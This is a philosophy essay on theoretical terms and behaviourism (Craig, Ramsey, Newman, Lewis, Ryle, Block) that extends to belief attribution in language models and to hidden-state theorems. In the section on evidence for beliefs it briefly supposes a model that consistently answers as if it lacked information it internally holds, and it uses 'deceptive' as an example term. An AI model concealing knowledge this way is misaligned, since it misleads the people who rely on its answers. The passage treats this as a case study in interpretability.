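In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that one can remove even the variable. To see why this might be possible, suppose the village theory lets us infer "Ann has a fever" from "Ann drank from the well." Then the theory also implies "If Ann drank from the well, Ann has a fever", which contains no theoretical term. The theory implies a conditional like this for every deduction it allows from one observation to another, so its observational consequences alone support the same deductions.

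This set is infinite, and for any set of axioms there must be a mechanical way to decide whether a given sentence belongs to it. Craig's method meets this requirement for any theory whose own axioms and proofs a machine can check.

1. A machine generates every possible proof from the theory, one after another. Whenever a proof ends in a sentence with only observational terms, the machine adds that sentence to a list: O1, O2, O3 and so on. This list alone won't do as a set of axioms, because a sentence that has not appeared after a million proofs may still appear later.
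2. We replace the nth sentence on the list with n copies of itself joined by "and". The new list begins O1, then O2 & O2, then O3 & O3 & O3. Repeating a sentence doesn't change what it implies, so the new list has the same consequences as the old one.
3. Now take any sentence, say one of 40 symbols. The 41st axiom contains 41 copies of something, so it is longer than 40 symbols, and so is every later axiom. If our sentence is an axiom at all, it must be one of the first 40. The machine runs until the original list has 40 entries, writes out the 40 axioms and compares them with the sentence.

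The repetition serves only to let a reader tell from an axiom's length how far down the list to look. The proof is correct and applies to practically any theory that can be stated precisely.

The result is useless as a replacement for science. In the village, a sensible person would choose the single axiom "Everyone who drank from the well gets a fever." Craig's system contains this sentence (possibly repeated thousands of times) along with infinitely many of its consequences, and doesn't single out the one that matters. Hempel notes that the method always produces infinitely many axioms, even when a few would be enough. Craig himself wrote that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". No one could write the list without first having the theory, because the machine produces it by drawing conclusions from the theory. The equivalent for a neural network would be a table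 of every input with its output, filled in by running the network.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1965 that eliminating theoretical terms wrongly assumes that the aim of science is successful prediction. He argued that people use the word "virus" because they want to talk about viruses. Craig's system has no sentence that means "Ben carries the germ", or even "Somebody carries the germ". His theorem therefore shows that we can deduce observations from one another without theoretical terms, but it does not support the stronger claim that we can translate those terms into observational ones.

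### The theoretician's dilemma

Some psychologists thought that the dispensability of theoretical terms was reason enough to avoid them. B. F. Skinner described a causal chain in which an observable event changes an animal's inner state, and that state produces behaviour. If laws connect the event to the state and the state to the behaviour, then a law also connects the event to the behaviour. Skinner concluded that by studying this direct connection we could avoid many "tiresome and exhausting digressions" through the inner state.

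Hempel turned this reasoning into the theoretician's dilemma, which concludes that theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they do their job of connecting observations. If they don't, they serve no purpose, and if they do, laws that connect the observations directly could replace them. Craig's theorem makes the argument for the second case rigorous, at least when the connections are deductive.

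Hempel replies that theories do more than support deductions. He imagines a theory with two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C". According to this theory, white phosphorus smells like garlic, causes skin burns, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether. It has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C. These seven statements have no observational consequences apart from truths of logic. If nothing is white phosphorus and nothing has that ignition temperature, all seven are true whatever we observe. Craig's replacement for the theory is therefore empty, and so is the theory's Ramsey sentence.

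Yet the theory is useful. A chemist who finds a sample with all five of the listed properties will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire in warm air. This conclusion is inductive, since other substances might have the same five properties. The theoretical term lets the chemist predict the result of a test that nobody has run on this sample, and nothing in the theory's set of observational consequences would support that prediction.

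The strength of this reply depends on where the inductive support comes from. Suppose that one sample in a thousand is white phosphorus, and that any other sample has a one-in-ten chance of having each of the five properties, independently of the rest. A sample with all five is then white phosphorus with a probability of about 99%. But a defender of elimination can use the same numbers to calculate that at least 99% of samples with the five properties will catch fire in warm air. This sentence contains no theoretical term, so one could keep it and drop the term "white phosphorus". Hempel himself notes in a footnote that Craig's theorem also covers theories with probability statements. Philosophers argued about the point for years. Hempel's supporters included Israel Scheffler and Keith Lehrer, and his opponents included Herbert Bohnert and Wolfgang Stegmüller.

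The example does show that preserving only a theory's deductive consequences is not enough. Someone who knew every relevant probability about observations might manage without the theory, but in practice people have a limited record of observations and use the theory to work out what to expect beyond it. Hempel also valued theoretical terms because they keep a science simple and suggest new experiments, which a list of consequences would not do.

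### Newman's objection

A deeper problem for the Ramsey sentence comes from M. H. A. Newman's 1928 objection to Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman relied on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that the members of any collection stand in relations that have any structure we like, provided the collection has the right number of members.

Suppose someone claims that a relation links three hidden things in a chain, the first to the second and the second to the third. Take a coin, a cat and the Moon, and define a relation R that holds between the coin and the cat, between the cat and the Moon, and in no other case. R has the required structure, and it counts as a relation because in logic any set of pairs does. We could do the same for any three things and, with more things, for any pattern. The claim that such a relation exists therefore implies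 only that there are at least three things.

Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928. Readers have usually taken the letter as a concession, but Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the published text is missing a crucial "not".

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied the objection to Ramsey sentences in 1985. In the village, the Ramsey sentence requires some property that all the drinkers have and that only people with a fever have. If every drinker has a fever, having drunk from the well is such a property, so the Ramsey sentence is true even if there are no germs. More generally, a Ramsey sentence adds little to the claim that the theory fits the observations, except that there are enough hidden things. If the villagers had blamed a curse instead of a germ, their theory would have had the same Ramsey sentence. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016)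 makes the related argument that identifying a theory's structural content with its Ramsey sentence gives implausible verdicts about which theories are equivalent.

If a neural network has enough distinct internal states, and any pairing of states with positions is allowed, then some pairing will make its states mirror the positions in a board game. Anyone who says that the network contains a model of the game therefore has to mean more than that such a pairing exists.

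Most replies restrict which properties and relations count. We could require that drinking from the well causes people to have X and that having X causes the fever. Having drunk from the well would then no longer qualify as X, because drinking doesn't cause itself. Alternatively, we could admit only natural properties, such as being infected with a certain species of bacterium, and exclude artificial ones, such as "being Ben or one of the ten drinkers". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis suggested restricting properties to natural kinds in 1984, and Gerhard Schurz did so specifically for theoretical terms in 2005.

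These restrictions work, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to reduce everything to observation, because "causes" and "natural" are not observational terms in the way that "drank" and "has a fever" are. We can't replace them with variables either, because someone could then choose an artificial relation in place of causation. Newman anticipated that defenders would have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and he doubted that they could. A realist about germs can accept these terms more easily, having never expected to describe the world in observational terms alone.

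Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks that whether the objection succeeds depends on how we read Russell. On one reading, our knowledge is what remains after we replace every non-logical term, including "drank" and "has a fever", with a variable. The objection then succeeds, because this knowledge is only about how many things there are. On the other reading, we know the pattern in which the relations hold between objects but not which objects they are, and Lutz considers this far from trivial. This second reading helps only if something besides structure determines which relations we are talking about.

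### Lewis's definitions by causal role

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, rejected the common view that scientists usually can't define new terms using only those that they already understand. His method combines the Ramsey sentence with Russell's definite descriptions. The Ramsey sentence means that something plays a certain role. Lewis defined the theoretical term as a name for whatever plays it:

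carrying the germ = the X such that drinking from the well causes X and X causes fever

As in Russell's theory of descriptions, "the" requires that exactly one thing fits the description. A theory with several theoretical terms defines them all together, as names for the only set of things that jointly fit the whole theory.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis illustrated this with a detective explaining a murder to a group of guests. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body and describes what each of them did. The guests understand "X" although nobody has told them who X is, since X is whoever did those things. If they later learn that Plum, and only Plum, did everything the story attributes to X, it follows that X is Plum. They don't need a further hypothesis to connect the two. Lewis thought that scientific identifications work in the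 same way. If biologists find that a certain bacterial infection plays the germ's role, then carrying the germ is having that infection.

This definition doesn't eliminate anything. The terms on the right-hand side only have to be ones we understood before the theory, and they may include "causes". The thing that plays the role is as real as Plum, and we may later discover facts about it that were not in the definition. If we defined a network's representation of a fact this way, as whatever state is caused by certain inputs and causes certain outputs, we would still be committed to there being a state inside the network.

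Lewis's requirement that exactly one thing fits the theory is hard to meet. If the definition leaves out "causes", four classes play the germ's role in the village, so the term refers to nothing. Restricting the candidates to natural properties makes a unique answer much more plausible, and Panu Raatikainen argued in 2021 that Lewis's account is in serious trouble without some such restriction. George Bealer objected in 1978 that Lewis's definitions are not proper definitions. In 2026 David Balcarras agreed, but defended Lewis's approach with some qualifications.

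It is also unclear how much of the theory the definition should include. If it includes the whole theory, a single mistake leaves the term without a referent, so physicists who held mistaken theories of the electron were talking about nothing. If it includes only part of the theory, someone has to choose which part. According to Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide this choice. A partial remedy is to let the term refer to whatever fits the theory best, but we would then need to agree on how close the fit must be.

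### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

So far the same questions have applied to all theoretical terms, but MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that psychologists were using such terms for two purposes. In their usage, an intervening variable is only a convenient way of summarising observations, while a hypothetical construct is supposed to exist in addition to those observations.

Their example of a pure summary from physics is electrical resistance. To say that a wire has a certain resistance means only that so many volts will produce so many amperes. From psychology they took "habit strength", which Clark Hull had defined in his theory of learning by this equation:

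habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of rewarded trials, w the size of the reward, t the delay before it, and t′ the time between the stimulus and the response. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl called the last factor "cumulative reinforcement". If i is 0.1, cumulative reinforcement is 0.63 after ten rewarded trials and 0.86 after twenty. They considered a critic who asks whether cumulative reinforcement really exists. The question can only mean whether the animal's responses depend on N in the way the equation describes. One could also group the factors differently, and by their count there are 15 equivalent ways to do so. No experiment on behaviour could show that one grouping is the true one, because all the groupings lead to the same predictions.

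According to the kinetic theory of gases, a gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics. With a few simplifying assumptions, this implies that the gas's pressure multiplied by its volume is constant at a given temperature, but nobody could deduce from this law that there are particles. MacCorquodale and Meehl use Hans Reichenbach's phrase "surplus meaning" for what the particle theory adds. The law could be correct even if the particle theory were false. By contrast, if Hull's equation fits the data, it makes no sense to accept the data and reject habit strength.

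Hempel did not accept that the two kinds of term differ in whether they refer to something real. In his view, to say that electrons exist is to say that the theory of electrons is true, and the same holds for habit strength. Even a term that we can define completely by observations, such as "specific gravity", refers to something if the theory is true. This is a reasonable point about the word "exist", but it doesn't affect the more useful part of the distinction, whether a claim could be false even though all the observational laws are correct.

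The distinction also affects what evidence is relevant. MacCorquodale and Meehl remark that Skinner used only intervening variables, so no discovery about the nervous system could count against his theories. Such discoveries can count against hypothetical constructs, so a psychologist who posits them has to make sure they are compatible with what physiologists know. Tests of behaviour are still relevant to a hypothetical construct, but no single test can define it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) therefore held that when no criterion fully defines the quality a test is meant to measure, researchers must investigate what they called construct validity, which involves finding out what accounts for people's performance on the test.

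MacCorquodale and Meehl were most critical of writers who shift from one use to the other. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, which commits them to very little. Later they explain symptoms by saying that libido flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels, which is an explanation only if something in the brain behaves that way. People can make the same shift with a language model. If "deceptive" summarises a model's false answers, no measurement of its activations could show that the word is wrong. But if someone says that the model gave those answers because it is deceptive, they are making a claim about its internals, and the answers alone no longer guarantee that it is true.

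## Defining mental states by behaviour, from Ryle to language models

In the 1930s, long before anyone called a language model deceptive, several logical empiricists, including Carnap, thought that such words only summarise what people do. Russell had constructed numbers out of classes, and they followed his example by proposing to construct mental events out of actual and possible behaviour. Putnam (1965) calls this doctrine logical behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior*. On this view, every statement about a belief, a desire or a pain translates into one about what a person does or would do. This is a definitional reduction, and "behaviour" here means the whole input-output function, because it includes responses to situations that never arise.

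Logical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish it from the methodological behaviourism of Watson and Skinner, who wanted psychologists to study only observable data. A psychologist could do this and still believe that a mind is more than behaviour.

### Toothache and thin ice

In 1935 Hempel, who was then much closer to Carnap's early views than he was in 1958, offered a translation of "Paul has a toothache". Among other things it meant that Paul weeps, that he says "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is wrong, and that an examination reveals a decayed tooth. (It also mentioned processes in Paul's nervous system, so even this translation was not purely about behaviour.)

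Gilbert Ryle's best-known example, from 1949, is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tends to say so, to agree when others say so, to skate warily and to warn other skaters. Ryle thought the belief consists of these tendencies, not of a further inner state that causes them. As Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ryle understood brittleness in the same way, as the fact that a glass breaks easily rather than as a cause of its breaking.

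Speaks (2006) notes in *Some objections to behaviorism* that it is hard to finish listing the behaviours that define a mental state without using other mental words. Warning someone, for instance, means trying to make them believe something. Russell could prove the laws of arithmetic from his definitions, but according to Putnam nobody ever reduced mind to behaviour in even one way.

### Beliefs and desires work together

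Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach gave a reason to think that nobody could define a mental state by behaviour alone. In Block's version of their argument, a behaviourist defines wanting an ice-cream cone as a disposition to grasp one when somebody offers it. But a person who wants a cone won't grasp it if she mistakes it for a tube of axle grease, and she may refuse it if she doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. Similarly, Ryle's skater, who believes the ice is thin, skates warily only if he wants to stay dry. If beliefs and desires have to be defined in terms of each other, neither has been defined by behaviour.

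Two people with different beliefs about rain can make the same choices about umbrellas if their desires also differ. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and would pay $4 to avoid getting wet, while Bob thinks the chance is 25% and would pay $8. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of $2 for each of them, so both will take it whenever they would pay less than $2 to avoid carrying it.

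Offering Ann and Bob money can reveal that they assign different probabilities to rain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a standard method based on the Brier score. A person announces a probability x for rain and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. People expect to earn the most by announcing the probability they believe. Ann, who believes 50%, expects 75 cents if she announces 50%, but only about 69 cents if she announces Bob's 25%.

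This method is good, but it only works on someone who wants money and values a dollar equally whether or not it rains. It infers a belief from behaviour by assuming a desire, as Chisholm and Geach would predict. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the payment and might not care about it.

A behaviourist could attribute a whole set of beliefs and desires at once instead of defining each mental state separately. Decision theorists do something similar when they reconstruct an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. This avoids the circle, but several sets may fit the same behaviour, as Ann's and Bob's do. Choosing between the sets again requires an assumption about what the agent values.

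### Pain that never shows

By the 1960s few behaviourists still hoped for full translations, but many thought the meaning of "pain" guarantees some link with behaviour, such as that people in pain normally wince or cry out. Putnam argued that even this is false. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it except calm verbal reports. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who also feel pain but pretend not to know what it is. If this story is coherent, "she is in pain" does not by itself imply anything about behaviour.

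Putnam argued that a behaviourist could not dismiss the story as untestable and therefore meaningless, because we could examine the super-super-spartans' brains even though their overt behaviour would not settle the question. Suppose that human brains emit waves which a simple scheme decodes into English, and that the decoded text matches what people are thinking. If the same scheme produces coherent complaints about pain from the super-super-spartans, we can reasonably conclude that they are in pain. Physicists reason in the same way when they infer from sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although they have never heated any cadmium there. Further evidence could overturn the conclusion, and Putnam's example is a second kind of wave that decodes into gloating about how well the Earthlings have been fooled.

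A behaviourist could argue that the super-super-spartans do have the right dispositions, because they would scream if they stopped caring about their families' honour. That may be true, but caring about honour is another mental state, so Chisholm and Geach's objection applies again.

Putnam argues that pains normally cause pain behaviour, and that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". He compares pain to polio. Doctors sometimes suspected that a patient with all the textbook symptoms did not have polio, and the discovery of the virus showed that some of them were right. If "polio" had just meant the symptoms, these doctors would have been contradicting themselves.

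### A machine that looks up its answers

An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is much harder to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. The earlier objections therefore leave room for a behavioural definition of intelligence. The best definition Block could formulate was that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" rather than "disposition" so that the definition would also cover intelligent people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.

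Block then described a machine that meets the definition. A team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. It repeats this search after every remark. The machine would talk as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

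For a language model, one could try to replace the network with a table that lists every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 20 tokens, the number of entries is:

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

A table covering sequences of twenty tokens, about one sentence, would have nearly 10¹⁴ entries for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Allowing one more token would make the table 50,000 times larger.

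Most of these inputs are gibberish, and leaving them out makes a table for single sentences much smaller. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. A table with one reply to each, at 100 bytes per reply, would need 100 petabytes, which is large but not absurd. But an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block also describes a smaller version that stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator contributes half the sentences, that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

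Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that it be feasible. I think this reply has to be right when the argument is against a definition, or at least the behaviourist has no good way to resist it.

A definition of "intelligent" has to give the right answer in every possible case, including cases that the laws of physics exclude. The argument would be the same if the table stored output probabilities instead of replies.

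The size of the table matters more for systems that people can actually build. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it could not hold even the table of replies to single sentences. If it converses sensibly for an hour, it must be doing something other than looking up stored conversations. But this conclusion depends on knowing the model's size as well as its behaviour. Block similarly argues that anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential search concedes that behaviour is not enough, because the definition puts a condition on internal processing. Ruling out the table also leaves open which of many more compact procedures the model uses.

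Behavioural tests can narrow this down a little. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick as evidence against critics who describe language models in terms that suggest look-up tables. Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which changed the pairings but preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36%. With randomly shuffled pairings it scored only 13%. A table of memorised pairings would not explain its success with the rotated colours.

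Block's argument also relies on our judgement that the machine is not intelligent. This is easy to accept for a lookup table but harder for another of his examples, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. Block thinks this computer is not intelligent either, and many people would disagree. He concludes only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent. He does not claim to know what kind of processing intelligence requires, and he allows that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent.

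### What survived behaviourism

Block (2001), in *Behaviorism revisited*, called behaviourism "a dead doctrine", but several current views keep part of it. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other inner states. Lewis's definitions by causal role are one version of this view. Chandaria and colleagues compare functionalism to defining a heart as something that pumps blood, whatever its material. Because functionalists define beliefs and desires together, they can accept Chisholm and Geach's point, but they no longer reduce the mind to behaviour. A functionalist can distinguish the two exclusive-or networks A and B, which give the same answers on bits, because their inner states play different roles.

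Daniel Dennett stayed closer to behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains his view that anything is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but still worth taking seriously because they help us represent real forces. A hoop's centre of gravity, for example, is in the empty space in the middle, so taking the hoop apart would not reveal it.

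Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A "glider" is an arrangement of five "on" cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Recording every cell of a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 bits per step, but if the grid contains only a glider, about 18 bits are enough to record its position, direction and phase. For Dennett, the glider is a real pattern because this much shorter description still predicts what happens, and beliefs are real in the same sense.

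This view does not require anyone to translate "believes" into behavioural terms, but it implies that we would have as much reason to attribute beliefs to Block's machine, if it existed, as to Aunt Bertha. People who find this absurd have a reason to care about internal workings. Others may think an impossible machine is a poor test for a concept used mainly for prediction.

Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, holds that having an attitude mainly means having dispositions that match a stereotype closely enough. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* he had already added dispositions to feel and think to Ryle's dispositions to act, so his account does not reduce attitudes to behaviour either. Because a match can be partial, the account suits people who half believe something, such as a man who tells everyone that his office has moved but keeps driving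 to the old one.

Language models provide similar cases. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A dispositionalist can describe exactly which dispositions changed without deciding whether the model really believes that the tower is in Rome.

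Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, contrasts his account with representationalism, on which a person believes something when a suitable representation plays the right causal role in their cognition. He objects that this assumes too much about how minds work. He imagines aliens who act, think and feel just as we do when we believe there is beer in the fridge, although nothing inside them resembles a stored record of this fact, and argues that it would be odd to deny that they believe it. A representationalist can reply that our dispositions tend to change together. When people learn that the fridge is empty, they stop walking to it, stop offering beer to guests and add beer to the shopping list. A single record that guides all these actions would explain why they change together.

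### Beliefs in language models

The same disagreement now extends to language models, whose internals researchers can inspect and change. Chalmers describes three versions of the task of working out what someone believes and wants. Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only the person's behaviour. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. For an AI system, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including weights, activations, inputs and outputs, along with relevant facts about the environment.

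Chalmers's goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Finding out which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers is willing to count attitudes in a thinner sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal.

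Chalmers concedes that one could in principle predict everything a model does from its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs. He defends attributing beliefs because doing so gives reasons and generalisations that people can understand. He also accepts that a model's internals may not fully determine its beliefs. On the most popular theories of content, what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings, so two systems in identical inner states could have beliefs about different things. If those theories are right, behaviour alone would not determine a model's beliefs either.

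Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, and that people understood each other for a long time without seeing inside anyone's head. They still look for beliefs inside language models because they think the models produce too little behaviour to interpret and have no clear preferences, while researchers have excellent access to their internals. The point about too little behaviour is weaker than it was in 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents and so produce much more of it.

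They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy, which means that what a probe reads from the state should usually be true on subjects the model ought to know about. Accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell had built probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

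Coherence requires that a model measured as believing a statement also be measured as disbelieving its negation, and that rephrasing the statement not change the result. An internal state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also pass this test. Uniformity requires the same method of measuring beliefs to work across subjects such as cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, because the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negated sentences.

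The last condition, use, is that the model must rely on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, this would be evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. They admit that such tests are difficult in general, because how a belief affects a model's behaviour depends on what else is going on inside the model. Chisholm and Geach's problem therefore affects tests of internal representations too.

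### What each side would accept as evidence

Someone who attributes beliefs on the basis of dispositions or interpretation looks for a stable pattern of behaviour. The model should give the same verdict when the question is reworded, draw the obvious consequences and act accordingly when a task depends on it. Chalmers suggests that consistently wrong answers indicate a false belief, while answers that vary with the prompt may be different judgements at different times. Answers that change with every rewording and do not affect anything else the model does would count against a belief. On this approach, a probe is useful if it helps predict what the model would do on untried inputs, but finding no single representation of truth would not show that the model has no beliefs.

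Herrmann and Levinstein would want to find a state that meets their conditions reasonably well. If no such state exists, they think describing the model as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. If a model tracked the truth in some piecemeal way, they would still grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation. A dispositionalist could agree with nearly all of this and disagree only about how to use the word "belief".

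The disagreement is harder to resolve for a model that resembles a super-super-spartan. Suppose a probe finds a state that is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, but on one subject the model always answers as if it lacked the information. A dispositionalist would look for a prompt that makes it reveal the information, or a task in which the model uses it. If such an input exists, the evidence for belief is behavioural. Otherwise, the case for belief rests on the internal state and on what the model does when someone intervenes on that state.

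## Theorems that build hidden states and world models out of behaviour

Mathematicians have reduced the hidden states of simple machines to behaviour, though Putnam complained that nobody had ever found even one way to do this for the mind. They define the states in terms of the machine's inputs and outputs, then prove that the defined states account for its behaviour as the hidden ones were supposed to. Newer theorems show that an agent's model of the world can similarly be recovered from its choices. "Behaviour" in these theorems means the whole input-output function, with exact output probabilities where a system is random. Nobody ever observes that much, so the theorems are about what behaviour determines in principle.

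### States as classes of histories

Suppose a machine reads bits one at a time and reports after each whether it has seen an even or odd number of 1s. An engineer would say that it has two internal states, "even so far" and "odd so far". We can define these states without opening the machine. We count two input histories as equivalent if the machine gives the same report after both, and still does whenever we add the same bits to both. The histories 1 and 0111 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not, because the machine reports "odd" after 1 and "even" after 11. All possible histories fall into two classes under this definition, and these classes are the machine's states.

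The construction is named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who developed it in the late 1950s. It has the same logic as Russell's definition of numbers, with "has the same possible futures" in place of "is equinumerous with". As with numbers, the definition requires a proof, in this case that a state and the next bit together determine the next state. Suppose that histories u and v are equivalent, but that u followed by 1 and v followed by 1 are not. Then some continuation z leads to different reports after u1 and v1. It follows that 1z leads to different reports after u and v, which contradicts the assumption that they are equivalent.

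According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can do a yes-or-no task of this kind exactly when there are finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class and is unique except for the names of its states. No finite machine can check whether brackets balance in strings of every length, because seven open brackets need a different ending from eight, and so every number of open brackets forms its own class.

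A machine may have more states than its behaviour requires. A device could count 1s in a cycle of four states (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and report "even" in states 0 and 2. It would behave exactly like the two-state counter, so no report could reveal whether it was in state 0 or state 2. But any machine that does the task must be in different states after an even and an odd number of 1s, because otherwise it would give the same report for both. Behaviour therefore determines which distinctions a machine must make, but not which others it makes.

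Finite testing does not determine even this much. A machine that counts correctly for a thousand bits and then always reports "even" passes every test up to that length. If the tester knows that the machine has at most m states, testing all inputs of up to 2m bits is enough, because two such machines that agree on those inputs agree on every input. But this limit is a fact about the machine's insides, like the model size that rules out Block's lookup table.

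### Replacing a hidden coin with a prediction

For systems with random outputs, the classes have to depend on probabilities. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, which describe a system's state by a list of predictions about possible experiments. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, derived them from an infinite table called the system-dynamics matrix. Each row is a history, and each column is a test, a sequence of actions and observations that might come next. Each entry is the probability that, after that history, taking the test's actions produces its observations.

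Suppose that somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. Here is a corner of the matrix, with an extra column for what an observer should believe about the hidden coin:

| History | Belief that it is the 0.9 coin | Chance that the next toss is heads | Chance that the next two are heads |
|---|---|---|---|
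| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Heads | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Tails | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Heads, heads | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.800 |

If p is the belief and P is the chance of heads on the next toss, then P = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Solving for p gives:

p = (P − 0.1)/0.8

After one head, P is 0.82 and the formula correctly gives 0.9. We can therefore replace every mention of the belief with an expression about the next toss, much as Russell wanted to solve for physical objects in terms of sense-data.

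We can also update the prediction without mentioning the coin. The chance that the next two tosses are both heads is always P − 0.09, so after another head the new P is (P − 0.09)/P, or 1 − 0.09/P. After a tail it is 0.09/(1 − P). Starting from 0.5, the rule for heads gives 0.82 and then 0.89, as in the table. These two rules and the starting value generate every probability that follows from the story about two coins.

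This works because each row is a weighted average of just two rows, one for each coin. The matrix therefore has rank 2, which means two columns are enough to calculate all the others. For instance, the chance of two heads equals 0.91 times the chance of heads minus 0.09 times the chance of tails. Singh and colleagues prove that a system of rank k needs exactly k such "core tests" for linear calculations. They also prove that a model with k hidden states never has a rank above k, so the list of predictions never has to be longer than the list of hidden states it replaces.

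Herbert Jaeger found a system of rank 3 that a finite predictive model can reproduce but no model with finitely many hidden states can. This is possible because the weights in a predictive model can be negative, like the −0.09 above, while probabilities of hidden states cannot.

When the observer can act, they can run the core tests as experiments. In an example from Littman, Sutton and Singh, a system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random and always shows 0. The action "reset" returns it to the right-hand end and shows 1 only if it was already there. The observer can record the chance that a reset shows 1 now, after one float, after two, and so on up to four, instead of the hidden position. At the start these chances are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375.

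These predictions replace only an observer's belief about a hidden thing. A second machine could contain no coins and instead store the number P, print "heads" with probability P, and then update P by the two rules. It would produce every sequence of tosses with the same probability as the machine with coins. But before the first toss, there is a fact about which coin the first machine will use, and the second machine contains no such fact. A defender of reduction could translate "it is the 0.9 coin" as "nine tosses in ten will be heads in the long run", which will be true of either machine half the time. This translation is about the future, though, and only the machine with coins already contains something that settles whether it is true.

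### Causal states and the geometry of a transformer's activations

Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction, uses the same construction. Its "causal states" are classes of histories that give the same probabilities to all possible futures, a definition that does not mention causes.

The definition has to cover all futures, not just the next symbol, because two histories can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. If you start watching at an unknown point, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether you have seen 01 or 10. After 01, this is because the random bit comes next, and after 10, it is because you are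 unsure where in the cycle you are. But the bit after next is certain to be 0 after 01, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 after 10.

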